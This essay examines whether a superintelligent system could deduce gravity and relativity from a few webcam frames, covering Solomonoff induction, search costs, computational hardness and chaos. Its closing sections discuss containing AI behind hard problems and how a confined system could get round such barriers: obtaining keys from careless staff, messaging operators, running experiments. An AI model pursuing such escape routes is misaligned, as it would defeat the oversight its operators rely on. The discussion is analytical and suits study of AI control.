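Yudkowsky's standard for how much anyone could learn from the frames is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every possible explanation as a computer program that outputs the observations, and gives a program of $l$ bits a prior of $2^{-l}$. Programs whose output disagrees with the observations drop out, and the rest keep their weights. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the probability of a sequence that begins with $x$ as

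$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\text{output of } p \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-l(p)}$$

For example, suppose the observations so far are 0101010101. A 12-bit program prints "01" forever, and a 20-bit program prints these ten digits and then nothing but 1s. Both programs fit the observations, but the first has $2^8 = 256$ times the weight of the second. If these were the only programs that fit, the next digit would be 0 with probability 99.6%.

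The method needs little data. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), if an $l$-bit program generates the sequence, the expected number of wrong predictions is at most about $1.39\,l$, or 1,390 for a 1,000-bit program, however long the sequence continues. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar limit for processes that involve chance, proportional to the length of the process's shortest description. A webcam frame contains millions of bits, so if a short program generated it, the method would predict well long before the end of the first frame.

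But this guarantee applies only to predictions. If two theories of gravity predict the same pixels, the method can predict those pixels perfectly without determining which theory is right.

No computer can carry out the full method. Some programs run forever without producing any more output, and no general procedure can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow, so nobody can finish the sum. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why a cleverer formula would not help. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and choosing the bit to which it gave the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities were equal. A computer can generate this sequence, but the program never learns to predict it. Every predictor that a computer can run therefore fails on some computable patterns and has to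 start with assumptions that suit some worlds better than others.

One such assumption is the programming language, which affects how long a program is. Someone could design a language in which general relativity takes a single bit. Defenders reply that the choice matters less as data accumulate, and that real systems can use computable approximations. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these replies conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge on the same predictions. Three frames would also provide little data for convergence.

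Yudkowsky uses the method only as an upper limit. He said he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its observations efficiently. We therefore need to ask what conclusions the frames would support if computation were unlimited, and how many of those a real system could work out.

### How much of a frame is about gravity

A 640 × 480 colour frame with 24 bits per pixel contains about 7.4 million bits, so three frames contain about 22 million. Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Still, if the laws of physics fit in a kilobyte of code, or 8,000 bits, then 22 million bits seem like plenty.

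Very few of the bits in the three frames concern gravity. Suppose each pixel covers a millimetre and the webcam takes 30 frames a second. Gravity makes the apple fall 11 pixels further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. If software locates the apple to the nearest pixel each time, the error in this difference is about 0.7 pixels. If all values from 0 to 100 pixels were equally likely beforehand, the three frames provide about five bits of information about the apple's acceleration. Locating the apple ten times more precisely would add only about three more bits.

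Three frames can't show whether the apple's acceleration is constant, because any three heights measured at equal intervals fit some constant acceleration, and testing this would take a fourth frame. The frames also don't show how far away the apple is or how much time passes between them, so the system could calculate the acceleration in pixels per frame squared but not in metres per second squared.

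Most of the remaining bits describe the apple's colour, the background and sensor noise. If two of the eight bits in each colour value were noise, each frame would contain 1.8 million bits of noise. titotal makes a similar point with a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on.

The blade of grass has the same problem. Its shape depends on the balance between its weight and its stiffness. A photograph isn't enough to determine either one separately, because a stiff blade in strong gravity can bend exactly as much as a floppy one in weak gravity.

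### Two apples and a breeze

In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but filming two apples to see whether they move towards each other would be a poor test because the attraction is so weak. titotal calculates that two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times as much.

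titotal then makes a slip by leaving out the apples' mass when working out how fast they would move. The correct acceleration is about $2.7 \times 10^{-11}$ metres per second squared, ten times the figure in the essay. In empty space the apples would therefore meet after a little over a day, where titotal has five days, and in ten seconds each would move about a nanometre. The argument survives the correction easily, since over three webcam frames each apple would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

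The webcam would show two apples falling side by side without approaching each other. To a system that knew nothing about the Earth, this would look like evidence against a force between masses. Henry Cavendish measured such a force between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a ball of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The apples attract each other too weakly for the webcam to record the movement, and no amount of thought about the frames would reveal it.

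General relativity is even harder to infer from the frames. At the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton's theory are around one part in a billion. An apple falls two centimetres from rest in three frames, and over that distance the correction is less than the width of an atom. Astronomers found the difference in Mercury's orbit, which turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38), and in starlight passing the Sun, which bends by 1.75 arcseconds, or about a two-thousandth of a degree.

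So the frames are equally probable under both theories and leave the odds between them unchanged.

### Other explanations that fit

Many other theories fit the frames. The table lists some, based mostly on titotal's examples, and adds an observation that would count against each.

| Explanation of the fall | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Everything accelerates downwards at a fixed rate | A weaker pull at high altitude |
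| The camera is in a spaceship that is speeding up | Objects dropped far apart that fall along converging lines |
| The ground attracts some unseen property, like electric charge | Different materials falling at the same rate |
| Masses attract by an inverse-cube law | The orbits of moons at different distances |
| Someone animated the scene | Nothing in the frames |

The webcam footage can't be used to distinguish an inverse-square law from an inverse-cube law because it covers such a small range of distances. The Earth's pull weakens by about three parts in ten million over a metre of height, while the measured acceleration is uncertain by several per cent.

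titotal also argues that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, counts heavily against Newton's theory. To explain the fall, the system would have to imagine an object off screen about $10^{25}$ times as heavy as anything in view. This is less persuasive. Solomonoff induction penalises long descriptions, and "$10^{25}$" is a short description of a large number. The better objection is that the theory needs a mass, a distance and a law of attraction, when a single number for the acceleration predicts the same pixels. Each extra bit halves the theory's weight, and nothing in the frames makes up for it.

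The last row of the table describes titotal's own test, in which readers see a picture of an apple and one of grass and are asked how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from them. titotal later reveals that both pictures were generated by computer graphics programs. Neither program contained Newton's law of gravity or Einstein's, so a system that confidently inferred either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about what produced them.

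A defender can reply that somebody must have made the pictures. Yudkowsky imagines simulating every universe with simple physics and looking for ones that contain the observations, however they arose. Perhaps few simple universes produce programmers who draw apples, so even an animation could be evidence about the physics of the animators' world. This answers the objection in principle, but it assumes unlimited computation.

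### From pixels to geometry

The case for the claim is strongest in its early steps. The first is to recognise a list of numbers as a picture, which is easy if the file lists the pixels in order. A frame of 307,200 pixels has only 78 possible widths, and the right one makes each pixel similar to the pixel below it. The people in Yudkowsky's story found the width of their grid this way. Compressed video would be much harder, and well-encrypted video would look like noise.

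titotal accepts that two frames might be enough to infer objects and three-dimensional space if the apple turns slightly as it falls. Markings near the centre of the red patch would move further than those near its edge, and some would disappear at one side while new ones appeared at the other. A solid object turning in three dimensions would explain these changes.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a later essay by a computer scientist, doubts even this step, because the system would first have to understand how light interacts with objects. titotal has the better argument. If a simple geometric rule about rotation predicts where markings covering 5,000 pixels will go, and saves three bits per pixel, it saves 15,000 bits, which is enough to offset a fairly long description of the rule. Choosing between two theories of gravity would save nothing, because the difference between them doesn't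 affect any pixels.

Some defenders extend the argument from geometry to light. A system might use the apple's shadows and highlights, and the way drops of water on its skin bend light, to work out how light travels. It might then study the light's colours and arrive at the physics of hot objects, which historically led to quantum theory. But a webcam reduces all the wavelengths of light to three numbers per pixel. titotal points out that even if the system could recover the original spectrum, it would not know what temperature is, which determines the spectrum of a hot object. The early steps need mostly computation because the evidence is in the pixels, but deriving the physics of hot objects needs measurements that the webcam didn't make.

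### Deriving relativity from other principles

The other main defence is that Einstein himself needed few observations. Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism give light a fixed speed, and Einstein developed special relativity by assuming that this speed is the same for every observer. He then reasoned that someone in a closed box could not tell gravity from acceleration, and used Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces to build general relativity on that principle. Yudkowsky notes that Riemann had worked out the geometry before anyone had a physical use for it.

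One of titotal's rival explanations, the accelerating spaceship, resembles an idea that led Einstein to general relativity. A system that knew every branch of mathematics could arrive at the theory the same way, and might prefer it to Newton's, in which gravity acts instantly across any distance. This is a good argument for the weak reading.

Einstein's example supports the strong reading less well because his starting points also came from observation. Maxwell's equations summarise decades of experiments with magnets and wires, and three frames of an apple do not reveal that light has a fixed speed. According to The Decoder's article *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, the researcher Zahavy argues that language models can't invent a cause for which language has no template. He concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity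 if given Einstein's assumptions. In the apple case, the system would have to find those assumptions itself.

How seriously it would take the theory depends on how long the theory is. General relativity fits on one line:

$$G_{\mu\nu} = \frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\,T_{\mu\nu}$$

But the symbols on the left stand for a long calculation with the curvature of space and time. If a full description of the theory took 20 bits more than Newton's, its odds against Newton's would be one in a million, and many people would say a hypothesis with those odds was under consideration. If it took 200 bits more, the odds would be about one in $10^{60}$. Nobody knows the true difference, which also depends on the programming language. The frames would not change the odds either way, so the dispute at this point is about the prior.

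### The camera and the scene

In Solomonoff induction, an explanation is a program that has to output the exact pixels. A program containing the correct laws of physics would therefore also have to specify the apple, the lighting, the background and the way the camera turns light into numbers. These could easily take far more bits than the laws. For example, the laws might take 8,000 bits, and the scene and camera a million.

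The prior depends only on a program's total length, so simple laws earn no separate bonus. A program with the wrong laws could rank higher if it described the scene more briefly. A typical one might draw a red disc with a certain shading and move it down by an amount that grows by 11 pixels each frame. It would include no planet, masses or curved space, but would predict the next frame about as well as general relativity.

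More varied observations would favor a program with real physics. Across a thousand different scenes, separate rules for each scene would make a program long, while a program with real physics would need to include its laws only once. Three frames of one apple offer almost no chance to save bits this way. This objection is also about evidence, since it would apply even to a system with unlimited computation.

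### What the search would cost

A real system also has to find the right program. Leonid Levin described a general method in 1973 that needs no insight into the problem. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a version that works in rounds:

1. Set a budget of $t$ steps, starting with 2.
2. Run every program of up to $\log_2 t$ bits. A program of $l$ bits gets at most $t/2^l$ steps.
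3. Check each program's output, and stop if one solves the problem.
4. Otherwise double $t$ and repeat.

For example, with a budget of about a million steps, each 10-bit program gets about a thousand steps and each 20-bit program gets one. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives the total time as at most $2^l$ times the time needed to run the successful program and check its answer, where $l$ is that program's length in bits. For a given program, this factor doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so in theory Levin search is as fast as any method up to a constant factor. In practice the constant is enormous. The next table shows how long it would take just to try each program once, at $10^{18}$ programs a second.

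| Program length | Number of programs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | $10^{18}$ | 1 second |
| 100 bits | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 40,000 years |
| 300 bits | $2 \times 10^{90}$ | $6 \times 10^{64}$ years |
| 8,000 bits | $10^{2408}$ | $10^{2383}$ years |

A 100-bit program is only as long as about twelve characters of text, but if it needed a thousand steps to produce its answer, Levin search could take 40 million years to find it on a computer that runs 10^18 steps per second. Even then, the search might not find the laws of physics, because many programs reproduce the three frames and the first one to match them might contain no physics.

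Hutter found a way to avoid the multiplying factor. His algorithm takes at most about five times as long on any well-defined problem as the fastest program that provably solves it, plus a fixed delay while it searches for the proof. For a 1,000-bit proof, his formula gives a delay of more than $10^{300}$ steps. He notes that the result doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. Finding the laws of physics from three frames is one of these, because nobody has defined what would count as a correct answer.

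AIXI, Hutter's design for an ideal agent, has the same difficulty. It uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its possible actions and chooses those with the highest expected reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents it in full. AIXI is uncomputable, and a limited version that does at least as well as any agent restricted to time $t$ and length $l$ needs about $t \times 2^l$ steps. Such an agent would have an important advantage over Yudkowsky's webcam, because it could pick up the apple and do experiments.

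These figures rule out blind search, but not faster methods. *The program is still there* (2026) describes Levin's bound as the standard upper bound on the time needed to find a program. Einstein did not try $2^{8000}$ theories, and a trained neural network also avoids going through programs one at a time. Several researchers describe language models as approximations to Solomonoff induction. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Grau-Moya and colleagues trained different kinds of network to predict the output of randomly chosen programs, and transformers did best. Sterkenburg gives the comparison with Solomonoff induction little weight, because any predictor that runs on a computer counts as an approximation to it for some choice of programming language.

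### Building knowledge in sequence

Searching in stages can take far less computation. Suppose a 300-bit program consists of ten parts of 30 bits each. If the system can check each part before moving on to the next, it needs to try only about ten billion candidates instead of $2 \times 10^{90}$. In his guide to the field, Hutter says that the first practical versions of Levin search worked partly like this, by solving easier problems first and reusing pieces of the solutions.

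*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that all learning has to proceed in this way. The essay distinguishes between everything that follows from the data and the much smaller amount that a system can infer at a given moment from what it already knows. For example, nobody learns to compute powers before learning to multiply. The author assumes for the sake of argument that three frames contain enough information to discover gravity, but still thinks that no superintelligence could make the inference without prior knowledge. A system could begin with the right assumptions built in, but somebody or something would have had to acquire that knowledge first.

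This computational objection is plausible, but the essay doesn't show how many steps discovering gravity would take, and the author admits that the number could be manageable. One example is also misleading. The essay treats the travelling-salesman problem as hopeless for a couple of hundred cities, but programs have solved far larger cases exactly.

Some readers of the essay pointed out that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, which suggests that a good learner can start with far less built-in knowledge than a trained language model contains. The author replied that a cell needs a lot of machinery to turn DNA into a brain, but agreed that smaller learning systems might be possible. Other readers mentioned AlphaZero, which needed no human games. The author answered that playing millions of games against itself counts as a lot of processing.

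A system with three frames could also use computation in place of data to do mathematics, which requires no observations. Given enough time, it might work through curved geometry and write down Einstein's equations. But unlike AlphaZero, it would not know the rules in advance and could not generate new observations of gravity. It would therefore need something like a telescope and a record of Mercury's orbit to find out whether Einstein's equations describe our world better than Newton's.

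## Whether hardness results limit a very capable system

Some writers argue that computation limits what any system can work out, however intelligent it is. A system with a telescope and a record of Mercury's orbit would have the evidence to test Einstein's equations, but it would still have to do the calculations.

### The argument from complexity

"Intelligence" has no technical definition, so nobody can prove theorems about what it can achieve. Hardness does have one, as Adams (2026) points out in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. Hardness is a property of the problem, not of whoever is trying to solve it. A hard problem is hard for every possible method, including any that only a superintelligence would think of, and for every machine that works on the same principles as today's computers. Adams expects AI systems to run into intractable problems just as people do,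 and suggests that engineers who want to contain AI should base the barriers on hard problems, as cryptographers do.

Knowing the rules that govern a system can be of little help in computing what it does. A single equation governs the electrons in a crystal, but writing down its exact solution for 28 electrons, on a grid with only 10 points in each direction, would take $10^{84}$ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead, and some of these are slow too, even when they run in polynomial time. Suppose that with 100 electrons, a rough method takes a minute and a more accurate one takes 100 minutes. If their running times grow as $n^3$ and $n^4$, then 10,000 electrons would take about two years with the first and 19,000 years with the second.

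Adams acknowledges that nobody has proved that P differs from NP. His examples of hard problems also weaken his argument, because they are NP-complete. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, but a barrier has to be hard in the particular case the AI system faces. Cryptographers rely on separate, less certain assumptions for that kind of hardness. In April 2026, Adams wrote that serious people were mostly not worried about strong AI defeating cryptography. Seven months later, the NSA warned of weaknesses that AI companies had found.

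Other writers go further and conclude that advanced AI will make little difference. *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out their argument and disputes almost every step. They argue that most useful tasks are hard, and that nobody can solve hard tasks except at small sizes. They infer that the best system will manage only slightly larger tasks than people do, and gain only slightly from it, even in the long run.

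### Typical cases and approximate answers

One of Adams's examples is choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. This problem is NP-complete, and 60 items have about $10^{18}$ possible selections. But if the limit is 20 kilograms and every item weighs a whole number of grams, a computer can solve it in about 1.2 million steps by going through the items one at a time and recording the best value so far for each total weight up to 20,000 grams. The problem is hard only when the weights and the limit are enormous numbers.

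Large practical problems are often manageable as well. One planning problem cited in the essay, translated into a satisfiability puzzle like 3-SAT, had about 20 million variables and 70 million rules. A program solved it in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. The computer scientist Ramez Naam, whose version of the complexity argument is criticised in the essay, had mentioned that some cases of protein folding are exponentially hard. AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of most proteins that crystallographers tried it on. This result is consistent with Naam's point, but it shows that the difficulty of the hardest cases was a poor guide to the difficulty of ordinary proteins.

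A worst-case hardness result is more likely to limit a system when someone has deliberately chosen a hard problem. Quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, usually takes about $n \log n$ steps for a list of $n$ items but can take about $n^2$. Programmers use it because the slow cases rarely come up by accident, although an attacker who supplies the list can sometimes force one.

Many tasks also don't need an exact answer. Go programs easily beat the best human players, even though nobody can play the game perfectly, since working out who should win from a given position may be even harder than the problems in NP. The essay quotes Aaronson, who says that to defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than ours.

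Approximation is less useful when a nearly right answer has no value. A delivery route 1% longer than the shortest uses about 1% more fuel, but an encryption key with one wrong bit normally turns the message into nonsense. Diagnosing a disease is somewhere in between, and researchers disagree about how much easier approximation makes such problems. The objections about typical cases and approximate answers therefore refute the claim that most useful tasks are too hard for a very capable system, but they give little reason to expect such a system to break well-designed encryption.

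### What faster hardware buys

A capable system might also use more computers. The following table shows the largest problem a computer can solve in a day at a billion steps a second and at a million times that speed.

| Steps needed | Original speed | A million times faster | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n^2$ | 9.3 million | 9.3 billion | 1,000 times larger |
| $n^3$ | 44,000 | 4.4 million | 100 times larger |
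| $2^{0.212n}$ (typical bit retrieval) | 218 | 312 | 94 more |
| $2^n$ | 46 | 66 | 20 more |

The solvable size grows by only 20 in the last row because a million is about $2^{20}$, and each doubling of speed adds one to the solvable size. Running a million copies of the system gives the same gain at best, since the copies can do no better than divide the search equally.

How much an extra 20 helps depends on the problem. In about a day, the faster machine could use Quickscore to diagnose a patient with 57 positive findings instead of 37, and the largest of the 48 difficult cases had 61. But searching for a 256-bit encryption key would still be infeasible, because it would take as long as searching for a 236-bit key on the slower machine.

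A better method can help more than better hardware. If someone found a method that solves the problem in the last row in $2^{n/2}$ steps, the original computer could handle a size of 92 in a day, well beyond the size it could reach with the million-fold speed-up. We know much less from complexity theory about whether such methods exist than Adams's argument implies, because for most of these problems nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible.

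### Small advantages that accumulate

A system's small advantages on individual tasks can add up to a large effect. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If no games were drawn, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

If a conclusion depends on a chain of 20 inferences and a reasoner gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right 36% of the time. At 99% per inference, it is right 82% of the time.

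This objection is persuasive for competition, business and scientific research, where there are many chances to benefit from a small advantage. It doesn't apply to a single secret that must be guessed exactly. A system that guesses a random 256-bit key a thousand times as efficiently as its rivals is still about as certain to fail as they are.

### The limit that chaos sets

Some predictions fail even when the calculation is easy. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for AI Impacts, analyzes a simplified game. Three discs of radius $R$ = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of $L$ = 5 cm between them. A ball bounces between the discs without friction, and we want to predict which disc it will hit next.

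Suppose we are wrong about the ball's position by a small distance $d$, measured across its path. The ball will then hit the curved edge of the disc at a slightly different place, where the surface faces in a slightly different direction. The angle of the surface differs by at least $d/R$, and the reflected path differs by twice that. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, the error has grown to at least

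$$\frac{2L}{R} \times d = 5d$$

After $N$ bounces, an initial error of $d$ grows to at least $5^N d$. An error the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, so we can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the disc.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
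| Width of an atom | 12 |

Each further bounce requires a measurement five times as precise, or about 0.7 more decimal digits, so ten more bounces require about seven more digits. The calculation itself is simple geometry, so greater intelligence would not help unless it led to better instruments.

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits the product of the errors in position and speed, and for an object as heavy as a pinball that product is tiny. Heninger's claim that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom is therefore too strict. By a rough calculation, an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second could be predictable for about 22 bounces before quantum effects interfered. This still doesn't make long-range prediction possible, because predicting ten more bounces would require a starting position about ten million times as precise.

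*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) extends the argument to other chaotic systems, including the weather and possibly the human brain. If small uncertainties in the brain grow quickly enough, even a superintelligence could not reliably predict how a person would respond, which would make people harder to manipulate. Heninger and Johnson found evidence that single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, but whether this affects the behaviour of the whole brain is unresolved.

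The statistics of a chaotic system may be predictable even when the details are not. Nobody could predict where the pinball would be after 30 bounces, but we might still know how often it hits each disc. Similarly, a forecaster can know how much rain a city usually gets in May without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day. In some systems, however, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

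### Hurricane forecasts and the two-week limit

Weather forecasting shows that there can be a lot of room for improvement below a limit of this kind. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's AI model predicts tropical cyclones three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. At the previous rate of progress, this improvement would have taken roughly a decade. The model uses data about 100 times coarser than traditional models of storm strength use, and it produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips.

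Part of the gain is over earlier AI systems. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports that the technique behind the model gave about a day more lead time on storm tracks than GenCast, DeepMind's previous system.

The model has also done well on live forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September, its storm track forecasts for the 2026 season had been more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones. The next month, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

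AI models still have trouble predicting storm strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that they were better than a leading physics-based system at locating the strongest winds, but tended to underestimate those winds. The center's Dan Brown told AFP that individual models can also change their predictions wildly from one run to the next (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). DeepMind's model now generates 1,000 scenarios for each storm so forecasters can estimate the probability of each outcome.

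Current AI models learn to forecast weather from about 40 years of past data, though researchers once thought this would take far too much data, with one estimate of $10^{30}$ years. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the old estimate assumed a forecaster would look for a past day whose weather closely matched today's. A neural network instead learns general rules for how weather develops, and can apply what it learned in one region to another.

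The training data also leave out small, fast processes such as individual gusts, where errors grow fastest. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that this helps, because the network learns the average effect of these processes without tracking them. In one family of models, the version that advanced 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that advanced one hour at a time. The figure of $10^{30}$ years was therefore a limit on one method, and so were the higher loss floors in early experiments with scarce training text.

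The limit for weather forecasts is less clear. The usual figure is about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace this figure to a 1966 estimate that errors double every five days. They also cite a later estimate that cutting current errors in forecasts' starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

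Vonich and Hakim then tested whether any starting conditions would allow longer forecasts. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, an AI weather model, to make its forecast match the weather that followed. Across 732 forecasts for 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set with longer adjustment, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

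These results depended on knowing the weather the model was supposed to predict, and nobody has a way to find such starting conditions in advance. Some of the adjustments also corrected for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim applied the same adjustments to a different model, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The experiment is therefore only suggestive evidence that the two-week limit is too low, and it doesn't show that more computation alone would make forecasts beyond two weeks possible.

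### Getting the answer another way

Someone who can't predict a system may still be able to control it. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it safely, so they rarely have to predict a chaotic series of bounces. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger takes this as a sign that chaos limits skill. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that control usually consists of avoiding such situations. Both points are sound, but the reply applies only when people can choose the situation, and forecasters can't steer a hurricane away from the coast.

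A system can often find out a fact without inferring it. A physicist who can't calculate a crystal's electrical properties accurately enough can make the crystal and measure them, because the electrons follow the equation whether or not anyone can solve it. In the sparse PCA example, data from about 3,500 more patients would allow a simple comparison to replace an infeasible search. A system can also learn general relativity from a textbook instead of inferring it from a falling apple.

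Changing the surroundings can also make an inference unnecessary. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of warehouses with barcodes on the floor, so that robots don't have to work out their location from what they see. It also lists ways the NSA has obtained encrypted information without breaking the encryption, such as intercepting computers in the post to add hidden hardware, or getting private keys through subpoenas and break-ins. Such workarounds are a serious problem for Adams's proposal to contain AI with hard problems, because the barrier fails if the system can get the key another way, such as from a careless employee.

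A system confined to a fixed set of observations lacks most of these options.

| Way round a hard inference | Example | Available to a confined system? |
|---|---|---|
| Run an experiment | Test a car battery with a voltmeter | No |
| Collect more data | Measure more patients | No |
| Ask someone | Ask the owner for the password | No |
| Look it up | Read a physics textbook | Only if its training or the data included it |
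| Accept an approximate answer | Use a slightly longer route | Yes, if one is good enough |
| Compute for longer | Search more possibilities | Yes, within its hardware |

The first three supply new evidence, and the last two reduce the computation needed or supply it. If the observations don't determine the answer, a confined system can't make up for the missing evidence with the options it has left. Hurricane forecasters, by contrast, can send aircraft into a storm to measure its current structure. Brown gives this as one reason human specialists still matter, since the model doesn't use those live measurements itself.

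Experiments need equipment and materials, they can fail, and other people may notice them. A faster computer doesn't make bacteria grow faster or shorten a five-year drug trial. So a system that has to experiment may take much longer to reach an answer than one that can calculate it, and someone who wants to stop the system has more time and more chances to find out what it is doing.

Confinement also depends on what the system can send out. If it can write messages to its operators, it can ask them a question or suggest an experiment, so it is no longer limited to the observations it started with.
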